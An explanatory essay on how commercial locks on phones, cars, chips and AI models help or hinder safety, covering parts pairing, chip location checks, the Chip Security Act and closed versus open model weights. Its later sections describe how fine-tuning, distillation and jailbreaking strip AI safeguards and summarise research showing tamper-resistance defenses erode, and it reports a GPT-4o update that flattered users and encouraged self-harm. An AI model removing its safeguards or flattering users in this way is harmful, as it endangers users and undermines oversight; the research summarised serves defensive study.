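# When Commercial Locks on Technology Help or Hinder AI Safety

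## What commercial locks are and what safety asks of them

A commercial lock is a technical, contractual or legal barrier that a vendor uses to keep others from changing, copying or inspecting its product. Phones, cars, tractors, game consoles and AI models all have them. Vendors have business reasons for these locks, but some also keep people from making a product dangerous, and some keep outsiders from finding or fixing its faults.

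The fingerprint sensor in an iPhone has a lock that both protects income and prevents a danger. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, each built-in Touch ID sensor shares a secret key with its phone's Secure Enclave, an isolated part of the main chip that stores the owner's fingerprint data and decides whether a finger matches. Apple gives each pair a different random key at the factory. When a finger touches the sensor, the pair uses the key to set up an encrypted channel for the scan, so the phone's main processor passes the data along but cannot read it. According to Apple's *Longevity, by Design* (2024), a phone with a third-party Touch ID or Face ID sensor turns off fingerprint or face authentication, though a button or camera on the same part still works.

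A rigged sensor could let a thief into the phone. Apple points to a 2023 study in which researchers used external hardware to get past three popular PC fingerprint sensors. The study shows that such attacks are possible, but it didn't test how well an iPhone would resist one.

The same lock ties the repair to Apple. Apple's *iPhone Introduction*, part of its repair manuals, instructs technicians who replace a biometric part to link it to the Secure Enclave with Apple's software over an internet connection. Apple denies that it pairs parts to win repair business and says it does less than a third of out-of-warranty repairs. But that figure covers all kinds of repairs, and an owner who needs a new sensor has to use Apple's part to keep fingerprint or face unlocking. Washington State lawmakers accepted the security reason for pairing, but narrowly. The legislature's *Final Bill Report ESHB 1483*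 (2025) describes a law that restricts pairing but allows it for biometric sensors, provided the maker does not bundle the sensor into a commonly replaced part such as the screen.

### Locks on devices

Firmware is the software built into a device, and signed firmware carries the vendor's cryptographic signature. The vendor computes a signature for each version using a private key, which it keeps secret. The device stores a mathematically related public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to make them. At start-up, the device checks the signature and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid.

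The developers of U-Boot, a start-up program for embedded devices, warn that if somebody can change the stored public key, "the verification is worthless". Designers therefore put the key in read-only memory or protect it with other hardware on the chip. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes how Apple builds the first code an iPhone runs into the chip during manufacture, together with the public key. That code checks that Apple signed the next program, which then checks the core of the operating system. If the phone cannot load or verify one of these programs, it stops in a recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings.

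Security engineers want this sort of protection regardless of its commercial uses. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes mechanisms for protecting firmware against unauthorized changes, detecting the changes that get through, and recovering from them. But an unauthorized change isn't always malicious. A signature check rejects a bug fix written by the owner as well as malware, because neither has the vendor's signature. The check also doesn't hide the code, so a vendor who wants nobody to read the firmware has to encrypt it as well.

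Parts pairing is software that refuses a replacement part until the vendor authorizes it. The device checks each part's unique identifier against the one it expects. Sometimes the owner loses only a feature. In mid-2024, an iPhone with a third-party display lost True Tone, which matches the screen's colour to the surrounding light. Apple said it had no calibration data for such displays and planned to let owners turn the feature back on. An earlier case is harder to explain. iFixit's *How Parts Pairing Kills Independent Repair* describes how an unauthorized replacement of an iPhone 13 display would disable Face ID, although the display is not attached to the part that lights up the face. iFixit has a financial interest here because it sells repair parts. By June 2024, Apple said it disabled third-party parts only when they were biometric sensors.

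Cars have a stricter version. The parts distributor LKQ described "VIN burning" to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for *Nixing the Fix*, the FTC's 2021 report to Congress on repair restrictions. In VIN burning, a carmaker ties a control module to a single vehicle identification number so that the module will not work in any other car. The FTC granted that this might make stolen airbags harder to sell, but thought carmakers could probably get the same benefit without greatly burdening independent repair.

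Copy protection is the encryption, passwords and authentication checks that keep people from opening or duplicating a copyrighted work. Software is such a work, so a tractor's code can have the same legal protection as a film on a disc. In the United States that protection comes from section 1201 of the copyright statute, printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. Without the copyright owner's authority, no one may bypass, remove or impair a measure that controls access to a work. The section also forbids making or selling tools designed mainly for that purpose. Some exceptions are permanent, and the Librarian of Congress grants others for three years at a time. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* explains that getting around a control on copying, unlike one on access, is not itself illegal, though what the person does next may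 infringe copyright.

The statute sets no minimum strength for an access control. A control qualifies if, in ordinary operation, a user needs some information or process authorized by the owner to gain access. A repairer may therefore break the law by bypassing even a weak lock.

Contract terms can restrict what buyers do with a product without any technical barrier. A buyer owns the tractor or the phone, but the vendor usually only licenses the software inside it. The Repair Association, which campaigns for independent repair, read the licences of 52 products, from phones to farm equipment, and told the FTC that basically all of the manufacturers restricted repair. The terms forbade changing the software for any purpose, decompiling it, or reverse engineering it (working out from the finished program how it operates). A criminal who wants to alter a device will ignore such terms, but a university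 researcher or a repair shop with a lawyer probably will not.

### Locks on AI models

The model behind a chatbot consists largely of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send text to the model and get text back through a website or a programming interface. They never have a copy of the weights, whereas an iPhone owner has a copy of the firmware, though Apple protects it.

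An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguish this from open-source software because developers who release weights often withhold the training data and some of the code. Outsiders can alter such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The release is also permanent, because people copy and share the files and the developer cannot recall them. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

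Developers use training, filters and monitoring as safeguards to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Filters and monitoring are separate from the weights, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them off. The training comes with the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behavior, whether to adapt it to a hospital's medical notes or to make it stop refusing dangerous requests. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of removing safeguards this way as minimal, and add that well-meaning users can weaken them by accident without standard tests detecting it.

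Keeping the weights closed blocks that route for outsiders, unless someone steals the weights or the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. It does not block jailbreaking, which in a closed-weight model means wording requests to get past the safeguards.

Keeping a model's weights on the developer's servers does not fully prevent copying. Someone can still copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it a large number of questions through the ordinary interface, recording the answers, and training a second model to answer in the same way. The second model may lack the original's safeguards. To make distillation harder, a developer can limit how many questions a customer asks or how much of the model's working the customer sees, but these limits also restrict safety researchers who use the same interface.

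### Why vendors lock their products

Vendors use commercial locks to stop copying, keep the income from repairs and accessories, limit liability, and withhold knowledge from rivals. Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a law firm's guide for manufacturers, sums up their case for restricting repair as intellectual property, product safety and warranties. That list omits repair income, so evidence about it tends to come from critics and regulators.

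Copying is the most straightforward of the four. The video game industry's trade association told the FTC that some console repairs require a technician to bypass the protections against pirated games. Consoles may then need to be authenticated again before they work, so that the maker can confirm the protections are still in place.

The best-known accusation about repair income concerns the tractor maker Deere & Company. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, recounts the FTC's January 2025 lawsuit, which alleged that Deere gave only its authorized dealers the fully working version of a repair program, and so steered repair work to them and away from farmers and independent shops. Deere settled in July 2026 and agreed to provide equivalent tools to both groups. No court decided whether the allegation was true. Similarly, if a device accepts only the vendor's own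 accessories, the vendor has no competition in selling them.

Liability is harder to judge. Manufacturers fear being blamed when someone else's repair goes wrong. They told the FTC about a phone that overheated on an aircraft in 2011 after a stray screw pierced its battery. Australian investigators thought an unauthorized repairer had probably misplaced the screw. Apart from this case, the manufacturers gave the agency no data linking injuries to independent or home repairs. In a passage that iFixit quotes, the FTC also found "no empirical evidence" for their concerns about liability and reputation. This lack of evidence is a reason to doubt that the risk is large, though a company can still sincerely fear lawsuits.

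Manufacturers also told the FTC that repair access would force them to reveal source code and trade secrets. The agency noted that they did not explain what kinds of secrets were at stake, and that information a manufacturer already shares with authorized shops might not qualify as secret. The manufacturers' argument is much stronger for an AI model, because its weights are very expensive to train and a rival with a copy could offer the same service without paying for training.

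### What safety needs from a lock

A lock's effect on safety depends on three needs that can conflict: prevention, inspection and fixing. Prevention means stopping harmful modifications, which are changes by a user or third party that make the product dangerous. Inspection means that people outside the company can look for faults, since the vendor's own staff will miss some and may have reasons to keep quiet about others. Fixing means that corrections for known faults reach the products already in use.

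The maker of an imaginary home router signs and encrypts the firmware and forbids reverse engineering in the licence. This lock stops a criminal from replacing the firmware with a version that spies on the household, because the router will not run firmware that the maker has not signed.

Now suppose that the maker's own firmware has a mistake in the code that checks passwords. The signature is valid, so the router runs the faulty code, and an attacker can exploit the mistake without replacing the firmware. A researcher who suspects the mistake cannot read the code without breaking the encryption, and may need a legal exception to do that. If the researcher finds the mistake anyway and writes a fix, the router rejects it, as it rejected the spyware, because the maker hasn't signed it. Every owner has to wait for the maker, who may be slow or may have gone out of business. Some vendors also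 charge for updates. A seller of refurbished servers told the FTC that manufacturers such as IBM refused firmware updates to owners who had not bought a maintenance contract.

A closed-weight AI model is like the router for prevention and inspection. Outsiders cannot remove its safeguards by fine-tuning because they do not have the weights, and they can study only what the interface returns and the contract permits. Only the developer can fix the model, but it can do so for every customer at once by changing the model on its own servers, which no router maker can do for routers in people's homes. With an open-weight model, any researcher can examine the weights and repair a copy, but the repair reaches only the people who choose to install it, and anyone who prefers the version without safeguards can keep it.

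## Comparing the vendor's interest with the public's

The lock on the imaginary router kept spyware out, but it also kept out the fix for a faulty password check. Someone judging a real lock has to weigh such effects against each other, and can begin with four questions:

1. Does the lock stop the harmful change?
2. Is it wider than it needs to be?
3. Can outsiders inspect the product?
4. Can somebody fix a fault once people know about it?

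Checking first whether a lock stops the harmful change saves work, because a lock that doesn't stop it has no safety benefit to weigh against its drawbacks. This check requires identifying the change, the people who would make it, and how they would respond to the lock.

A lock is too broad if a narrower one would stop nearly the same changes. Washington State's legislators chose a narrower rule when they let manufacturers use parts pairing for fingerprint sensors, but not for sensors bundled with a screen. A vendor that compares its lock only with having no lock hasn't addressed whether a narrower one would be enough.

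The router's lock hindered both inspection and fixing, which depend on each other. If outsiders can find a flaw but nobody can fix it, owners may be worse off than if nobody had noticed it, since publishing the flaw also helps attackers.

### Two decision rules

The vendor and the public weigh different things. A vendor locks its product if

*R* + *L* > *C*

where *R* is the revenue that the lock protects, *L* is the liability that the vendor avoids, and *C* is the cost of the lock, including engineering, customer support and lost sales to people who dislike it. The public gains from the lock if

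*H* > *F* + *V*

where *H* is the harm that the lock prevents, *F* is the harm from faults that stay unfound or unfixed because of it, and *V* is the lost value of repairs. Each quantity covers one year and compares the locked product with the same product unlocked.

The two rules share no terms, so a vendor can decide correctly by its own rule without considering safety. Liability comes closest to linking them. If courts make vendors pay for injuries that follow a modification, *L* grows with *H*, and the vendor's decision moves closer to the public's.

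Protected revenue is missing from the public's rule because most of it is just money moving from customers to the vendor. If a dealer charges $400 for a repair that an independent shop would do equally well for $250, the extra $150 goes from the owner to the dealer, and the public as a whole loses nothing. *V* covers real losses, such as a tractor that sits idle during the harvest or a phone that its owner throws away because a part is unavailable.

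A vendor could object that revenue from locks pays for developing the next product, which the public also wants. This argument has some force for locks against copying, since a company may not develop a product if it expects rivals to copy it. It is weaker for repair income, though a vendor might say that this income lets it sell the product for less.

Both sides of the public's rule need estimates:

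*H* = (harmful modifications without the lock − harmful modifications with it) × average cost of one

*F* = (chance that outsiders find a serious flaw in time without the lock − the same chance with it) × damage the flaw would do

This version of *F* would be larger if it included flaws that people find but cannot fix. *F* is also much harder to estimate than *H*, because a company can count accidents involving modified products, but nobody can count the flaws that a researcher would have found if the code had been readable. Comparing only the harms that can be counted will therefore favour the lock.

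### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company sells electric scooters, and each year 200 owners alter the software to remove the speed limit. The resulting injuries and damage cost an average of $50,000 per altered scooter. The scooters' battery software also has a flaw that could start fires and do $60 million of damage. As long as anyone can read the code, outsiders have a 40% chance each year of finding the flaw in time.

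The company considers a full lock, which signs and encrypts all the software and pairs the battery and motor with the scooter. The lock reduces harmful modifications from 200 to 40 a year, preventing 160 × $50,000 = $8 million of harm. But it also reduces the chance that outsiders find the battery flaw in time from 40% to 20%, which adds an expected 0.20 × $60 million = $12 million of harm and leaves the public $4 million a year worse off.

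A narrow lock would protect only the part of the software that sets the top speed and leave the rest readable. Preventing 140 modifications would save the public $7.0 million. The chance of finding the flaw would fall only to 36%, which would cost the public $2.4 million, leaving it $4.6 million better off overall.

| | No lock | Narrow lock | Full lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful modifications a year | 200 | 60 | 40 |
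| Harm prevented | none | $7.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Chance that outsiders find the flaw in time | 40% | 36% | 20% |
| Expected loss from missing the flaw | none | $2.4 million | $12.0 million |
| Net result for the public | 0 | +$4.6 million | −$4.0 million |
| Revenue protected for the vendor | none | $2 million | $15 million |

The table leaves out lost repairs, which would make the full lock look even worse because of its paired parts. If the two locks cost about the same to build and avoid about the same liability, the vendor picks the full lock because it protects $13 million more revenue. Compared with the narrow lock, the full lock stops only 20 more modifications, worth $1 million, and adds $9.6 million in expected fire damage. To change the vendor's choice, a government would have to ban the full lock or reduce its value to the vendor by at least $13 million a year.

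The result depends on the cost of the flaw. For the public, the full lock is better than no lock if the flaw would cost less than $8.0 million ÷ 0.20 = $40 million. But the narrow lock is better than the full one unless the flaw would cost less than $1.0 million ÷ 0.16 = $6.25 million. With a $20 million flaw, for example, the vendor could truthfully say that its full lock made people safer than no lock, even though the narrow lock would have made them safer still.

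The result is also sensitive to the chances of discovery, which are the least certain numbers in the example. With a $60 million flaw, the full lock breaks even with no lock if it lowers the chance by about 13 percentage points instead of 20, and nobody can measure the chance that precisely. The comparison between the narrow and full locks is more robust, because the full lock breaks even with the narrow one only if it lowers the chance by less than two points more than the narrow one does.

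### Four combinations of interests

Taking the vendor's and the public's decisions together gives four possible combinations.

| | The public gains from the lock | The public loses from the lock |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor wants the lock | Perhaps closed weights for an AI model with dangerous abilities | Code that stops a train after a rival workshop services it |
| The vendor does not want the lock | Perhaps location checks on AI chips | A signature check on the dimmer of a desk lamp |

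Where the vendor's and the public's interests agree, a government has little to do. A developer may keep a model's weights closed to protect its investment and prevent misuse as a side effect, and no company will bother to lock a lamp, since neither it nor the public needs the lock. The interests can also conflict. Researchers in Poland reported finding code that locked trains made by Newag, though the company denies planting it. If Newag did plant the code, it would be a lock that only the vendor wants.

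When only the public wants a lock, the vendor has no reason to build it and may have reasons to argue against it. The best current example is a set of proposed locks on the chips that train and run AI models. US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers get around them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs many of these chips, admitted that this smuggling happens to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

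Here the harmful change is to a chip's location or user, and the chip itself may stay as Nvidia made it. One proposal is to check where each chip is, and another is to let somebody slow down or switch off a chip remotely. The public gains only if the export controls do some good, which some people dispute. But a government that has already adopted the controls has to decide whether a lock would help enforce them.

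### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has limited its own chips before. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards intended for video games. Miners earn currency by having a computer repeat a calculation as fast as possible, which graphics chips do well. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that Nvidia would limit mining through the driver for a new card, the RTX 3060. A driver is the software a computer uses to control a part such as a graphics card. This one would look for signs of the calculation used to mine Ethereum, then the most profitable currency to mine with graphics cards, and cut the mining speed by about half.

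The same announcement introduced a separate line of Nvidia chips for miners, with no display outputs. Nvidia's motive was therefore commercial. It could keep gamers supplied and still sell to miners. The public benefited little, if at all, apart from gamers who found it easier to buy a card.

An Nvidia spokesman, quoted in techyes' *Nvidia will not reduce 3060 ti 3070 3080 3090 eth mining*, said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent the removal of the mining limit. Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that lifted the limit on some cards. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on the limited cards.

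Nvidia could evidently build a product that recognized one kind of work and slowed it down, at least when it had a business reason. The limit's failure is a warning for anyone planning limits on AI chips. Miners had physical possession of the cards and earned money from any speed they recovered. The buyer of a smuggled AI chip also has physical possession of it, and a large company or a government could spend far more than miners on defeating a limit.

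### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August 2025 Nvidia published a statement strongly opposing remote limits. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published it after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips. Nvidia was therefore reassuring Chinese customers as well as arguing with American policymakers.

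Nvidia's statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects built-in controls that could disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent. It argues that such a control is a single point of failure. A chip with a remote off switch has to accept a command and check who sent it. If the check relies on a secret key, anyone who steals the key or finds a mistake in the check can turn off every chip with that switch. Nvidia's chips are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as data centers.

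Good security normally relies on layers, so that one flaw cannot bring down a whole system, but a kill switch bypasses all of them. A company can correct a software mistake with an update, but Nvidia calls a switch wired into the chip "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications strongly, but the government could decrypt them using stored copies of the keys. Researchers then found flaws that could have let others tamper with the system. Nvidia adds that users trusted the system less simply because the government had access.

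This argument concerns *F* in the public's decision rule. If an attack on a flaw in a kill switch could do $10 billion of damage, to take another invented figure, each extra percentage point in the yearly chance of an attack would add $100 million a year to the expected damage. The kill switch would have to prevent a great deal of harm to make up for that.

The argument is strong against a secret off switch wired into every chip, but it does not rule out all controls. The keys that vendors use to sign firmware are also single points of failure. A thief with Apple's signing key could write malicious software that iPhones would accept as genuine. Vendors accept this risk because signature checks keep out so much other malicious software. A single point of failure is therefore a risk to weigh against a lock's benefits.

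Nvidia also accepts optional software tools that the user controls, and gives features for finding a lost phone as an example. But smugglers would turn off a tool that revealed them. A check meant to catch them has to work without the consent of whoever holds the chip, and Nvidia objects to checks that work this way.

A location check would do less damage than a kill switch if it went wrong. Someone who broke into the checking system might fake a chip's position or learn roughly where other chips were, but could not turn off a hospital scanner unless the system could also send commands. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory checks, says that location checks using timed signals protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. How true that is would depend on who ran the system and what records it kept.

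Industry has also argued that such checks might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Representative Bill Foster remembers otherwise. He recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him in private that they could of course do it, though they never put that in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The account rests on Foster's memory of a private conversation, and he has a stake in the matter as a cosponsor of the tracking bill, but Nvidia's later actions are consistent with his account.

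### What a location check can do

The most developed method of locating a chip measures how long it takes to reply to a message, or "ping", from a trusted server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives one millisecond after the ping is sent, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area.

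A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A chip in Beijing therefore cannot pass for one beside a server in Singapore by reporting a false address. The smuggler would have to extract the secret key that identifies the chip and use it to answer from another machine in Singapore, so the method's security depends on how well the chip protects its key.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, assessed these methods in September 2026. *Tracking AI Chips* finds that the most robust and practical approach would be timed signals, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads. The system would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, at a cost that is feasible but not trivial. CSET also finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have had too little attention.

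Location checks are imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying a summary of CSET's work, puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to about a third of a millisecond in the signal's round-trip time. That would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell which of two neighbouring data centers held a chip. Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in another country without moving any hardware, and the check will correctly show that the chip is where it should be.

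Location checks therefore do less well than a working kill switch on the first of the four questions, because they don't stop a smuggled chip from running. They look better on the other three, provided that the designers publish how the system works and can update its software. As with the narrow and full locks on the scooter, the stronger lock prevents more misuse, but a flaw in it could do far more harm.

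The mining limit suggests another advantage of location checks. Miners who removed the limit had a full-speed card, and nobody had reason to notice. Someone who disables a location check also keeps a working chip, but the chip stops responding to the checks, which gives inspectors a reason to look into it. This works only if somebody records where each chip should be and investigates those that stop responding.

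### Nvidia's changing position

Under the vendor's decision rule, Nvidia had little to gain from a location check. It would protect no obvious revenue, cost money to build, and perhaps drive away buyers who distrusted an American tracking system. It might also expose sales that ended up in China. In her opening remarks at the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having spent years raising profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

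Huang told the committee that Nvidia had complied with the controls, but the company has also wanted to sell more to China. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, published in December 2026, describes a lobbying effort led by Nvidia's general counsel. This commercial interest would have given Nvidia reason to oppose the checks even if they were safe, though it doesn't make the company's security argument wrong.

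Three firms, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders that better location verification would raise chip sales and speed up export approvals. The firms acknowledged that they develop location technology and would benefit, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Their self-interest is as clear as Nvidia's, but they may still be right about approvals. If the government grants more export licences for chips it can track, tracking would protect chipmakers' revenue, and they may want it.

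On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which rent out AI chips, to use a location tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool, introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips. In 2025 the company confirmed to Reuters that the technology could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The 2026 announcement presented the tool as a way to combat smuggling.

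This is a considerable change from August 2025, when Nvidia defended optional software. A neocloud outside the United States must now accept the tool as a condition of buying. But the data still pass through the customer, which is a weakness if the customer is helping the smugglers. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, and having a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

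Voltgrid News points out other gaps. Nvidia has not given a start date, listed the chip models or explained what happens to a company that refuses. The tool relies on signed reports from the chip itself, which only the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support. That excludes the older H200, which the US government still allows into China case by case.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the copy of the official record in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances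 in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

The bill leaves the choice of lock to the Commerce Department. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, and location checks using timed signals. The department could also approve other mechanisms. None of the three listed options is a kill switch, so Nvidia's main argument from August 2025 does not directly apply to them.

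Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the Act that the committee approved. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the department would have to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad. By then, it would also have to issue a rule requiring reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, including when there is evidence of tampering. These reports would give inspectors the leads from chips that stop responding.

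Rehman, who has no legal training, makes two main criticisms of the bill. It calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits, so a smuggler who knows the date could move chips before the inspectors arrive. Its deadlines are also longer than those in the original bill, which allowed 180 days for the basic mechanism. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, and it could decide not to. If the department ever considered a remote limit, it would presumably do so at that stage, and Nvidia's argument about a single point of failure would then matter a good deal.

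Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga's chip security amendment to the House version, proposed in June 2026, opened with an assessment of possible mechanisms. By July, sources quoted in the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) expected the Senate version to include this bill and two other chip bills.

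On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to attach all three measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already accepted the plan. That morning, before the hearing, the head of one advocacy group had estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). Scott's approval probably makes that estimate too low, but a year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to have a related measure removed from the defense bill.

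As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law, and congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defense bill. If the final bill keeps the committee's deadlines and becomes law in December, the first mandatory checks would have to begin by December 2027, and any stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030.

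## Whether closed weights prevent harmful modification

The strongest AI models on sale all have closed weights. With some exceptions, this prevents outsiders from fine-tuning those models to remove their safeguards, which is the harmful modification at issue here. Outsiders can still do this to a similar model whose weights another developer has released, and by 2026 such a model usually appeared within months.

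### What the developer controls

A developer with closed weights can refuse to let anyone fine-tune the model. If it sells fine-tuning as a service, the training happens on its own servers, so it can check the customer's data beforehand and test the altered model afterwards. These checks are imperfect, and *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which harmful training data got past such checks. But the developer still hosts the altered model and can shut it off.

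Every request to a closed model also passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can ask customers who they are, watch for misuse and suspend accounts. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers that opposes closure, grants that OpenAI and Anthropic measurably lower several kinds of risk by restricting access to their weights and filtering inputs and outputs.

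The developer of a closed model can also change or withdraw it for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

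A developer loses all of these powers when it releases the weights, because they depend on the model running on the developer's computers. Someone who runs a downloaded copy has no account to suspend, sends no requests that the developer could read, and can ignore updates. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

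Once a model's weights are released, a safeguard can last only if it is part of the weights and survives deliberate changes to them. Researchers have spent several years trying to achieve this property, called tamper resistance.

### How current models withstand tampering

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare models and defenses under the same conditions, since earlier teams had each tested their own defense differently. They subjected 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights to nine kinds of tampering, some malicious and others imitating a well-meaning user who fine-tunes a model on harmless data. For each pairing of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result.

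An automated judge scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The team counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition the results would have been misleading, because a model that has lost much of its ability may comply with every request but be of little use to a criminal. When the team maximized harmfulness alone, one model's accuracy on the test fell from 59% to 18%.

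All 21 models reached a worst-case score above 0.74. Among the models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no added defense, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Tampering accounts for only part of these scores, since one of these models already scored 0.64 as released. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, though by less.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering, mostly without success. One method, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the hardened model scored only about 0.18 on the general test before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version. Few developers would accept such a loss for so little protection.

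Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses themselves to three models. No defense withstood all the attacks while leaving the model useful. Some did better against a weakened attack in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. After tuning, a defense called Booster cut one model's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version, neither of the two tuned defenses kept the score below 0.82.

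These are small models by the standards of 2026. Shorter trials on two larger ones, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, gave scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone didn't protect them. The benchmark covers only defenses that train a model to refuse, not models that lack dangerous knowledge in the first place.

### Why defenses erode

The developer has to finish a defense before releasing the weights, but an attacker can study the released model before deciding how long to train it. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tests the consequences of this advantage. It surveys 15 recent defenses and finds two broad strategies. Anchoring tries to prevent the model from learning harmful behavior. Self-destruction lets the model learn the behavior but tries to make its general abilities collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

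All 15 defenses assume a limited attacker. Some protect the model against changes up to a certain size, and some against a short simulated attack. Others scramble the model's internal response to harmful text, or make the model lose ability as it learns harmful behavior. Nothing limits the attacker after release, so enough further training should move the model out of the region the defense covers.

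To check this prediction, the team applied six of the defenses to four open-weight models and attacked each defended model at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. Each run trained the model three times on the same 9,000 harmful examples, and the researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points along the way. They attacked the undefended models in the same way for comparison. They didn't adapt the attack to any defense, but only continued the training.

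In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale. On Llama 3.1, at the highest training speed, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defenses made practically no difference by the end.

Individual increases varied widely around this average, from 0.022 to 0.520. A defense called VAA kept one model, Zephyr, at or below 0.069 throughout, but this version of Zephyr scored only 0.425 for general ability at release, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. In some other runs, harmfulness rose while ability fell, which is partly what a self-destruction defense is meant to achieve.

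The study used one dataset and ran each combination only once, so the figures for individual defenses are uncertain. The direction of the result is much less uncertain because it was the same in every run. Even the success with Zephyr is provisional, because a real attacker could continue beyond three passes.

### Training against a stronger attack

If defenses fail because they prepare for a short attack, one remedy is to prepare for a longer one. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a method that does this through adversarial training, in which the developer attacks its own model during training and teaches it to stay safe.

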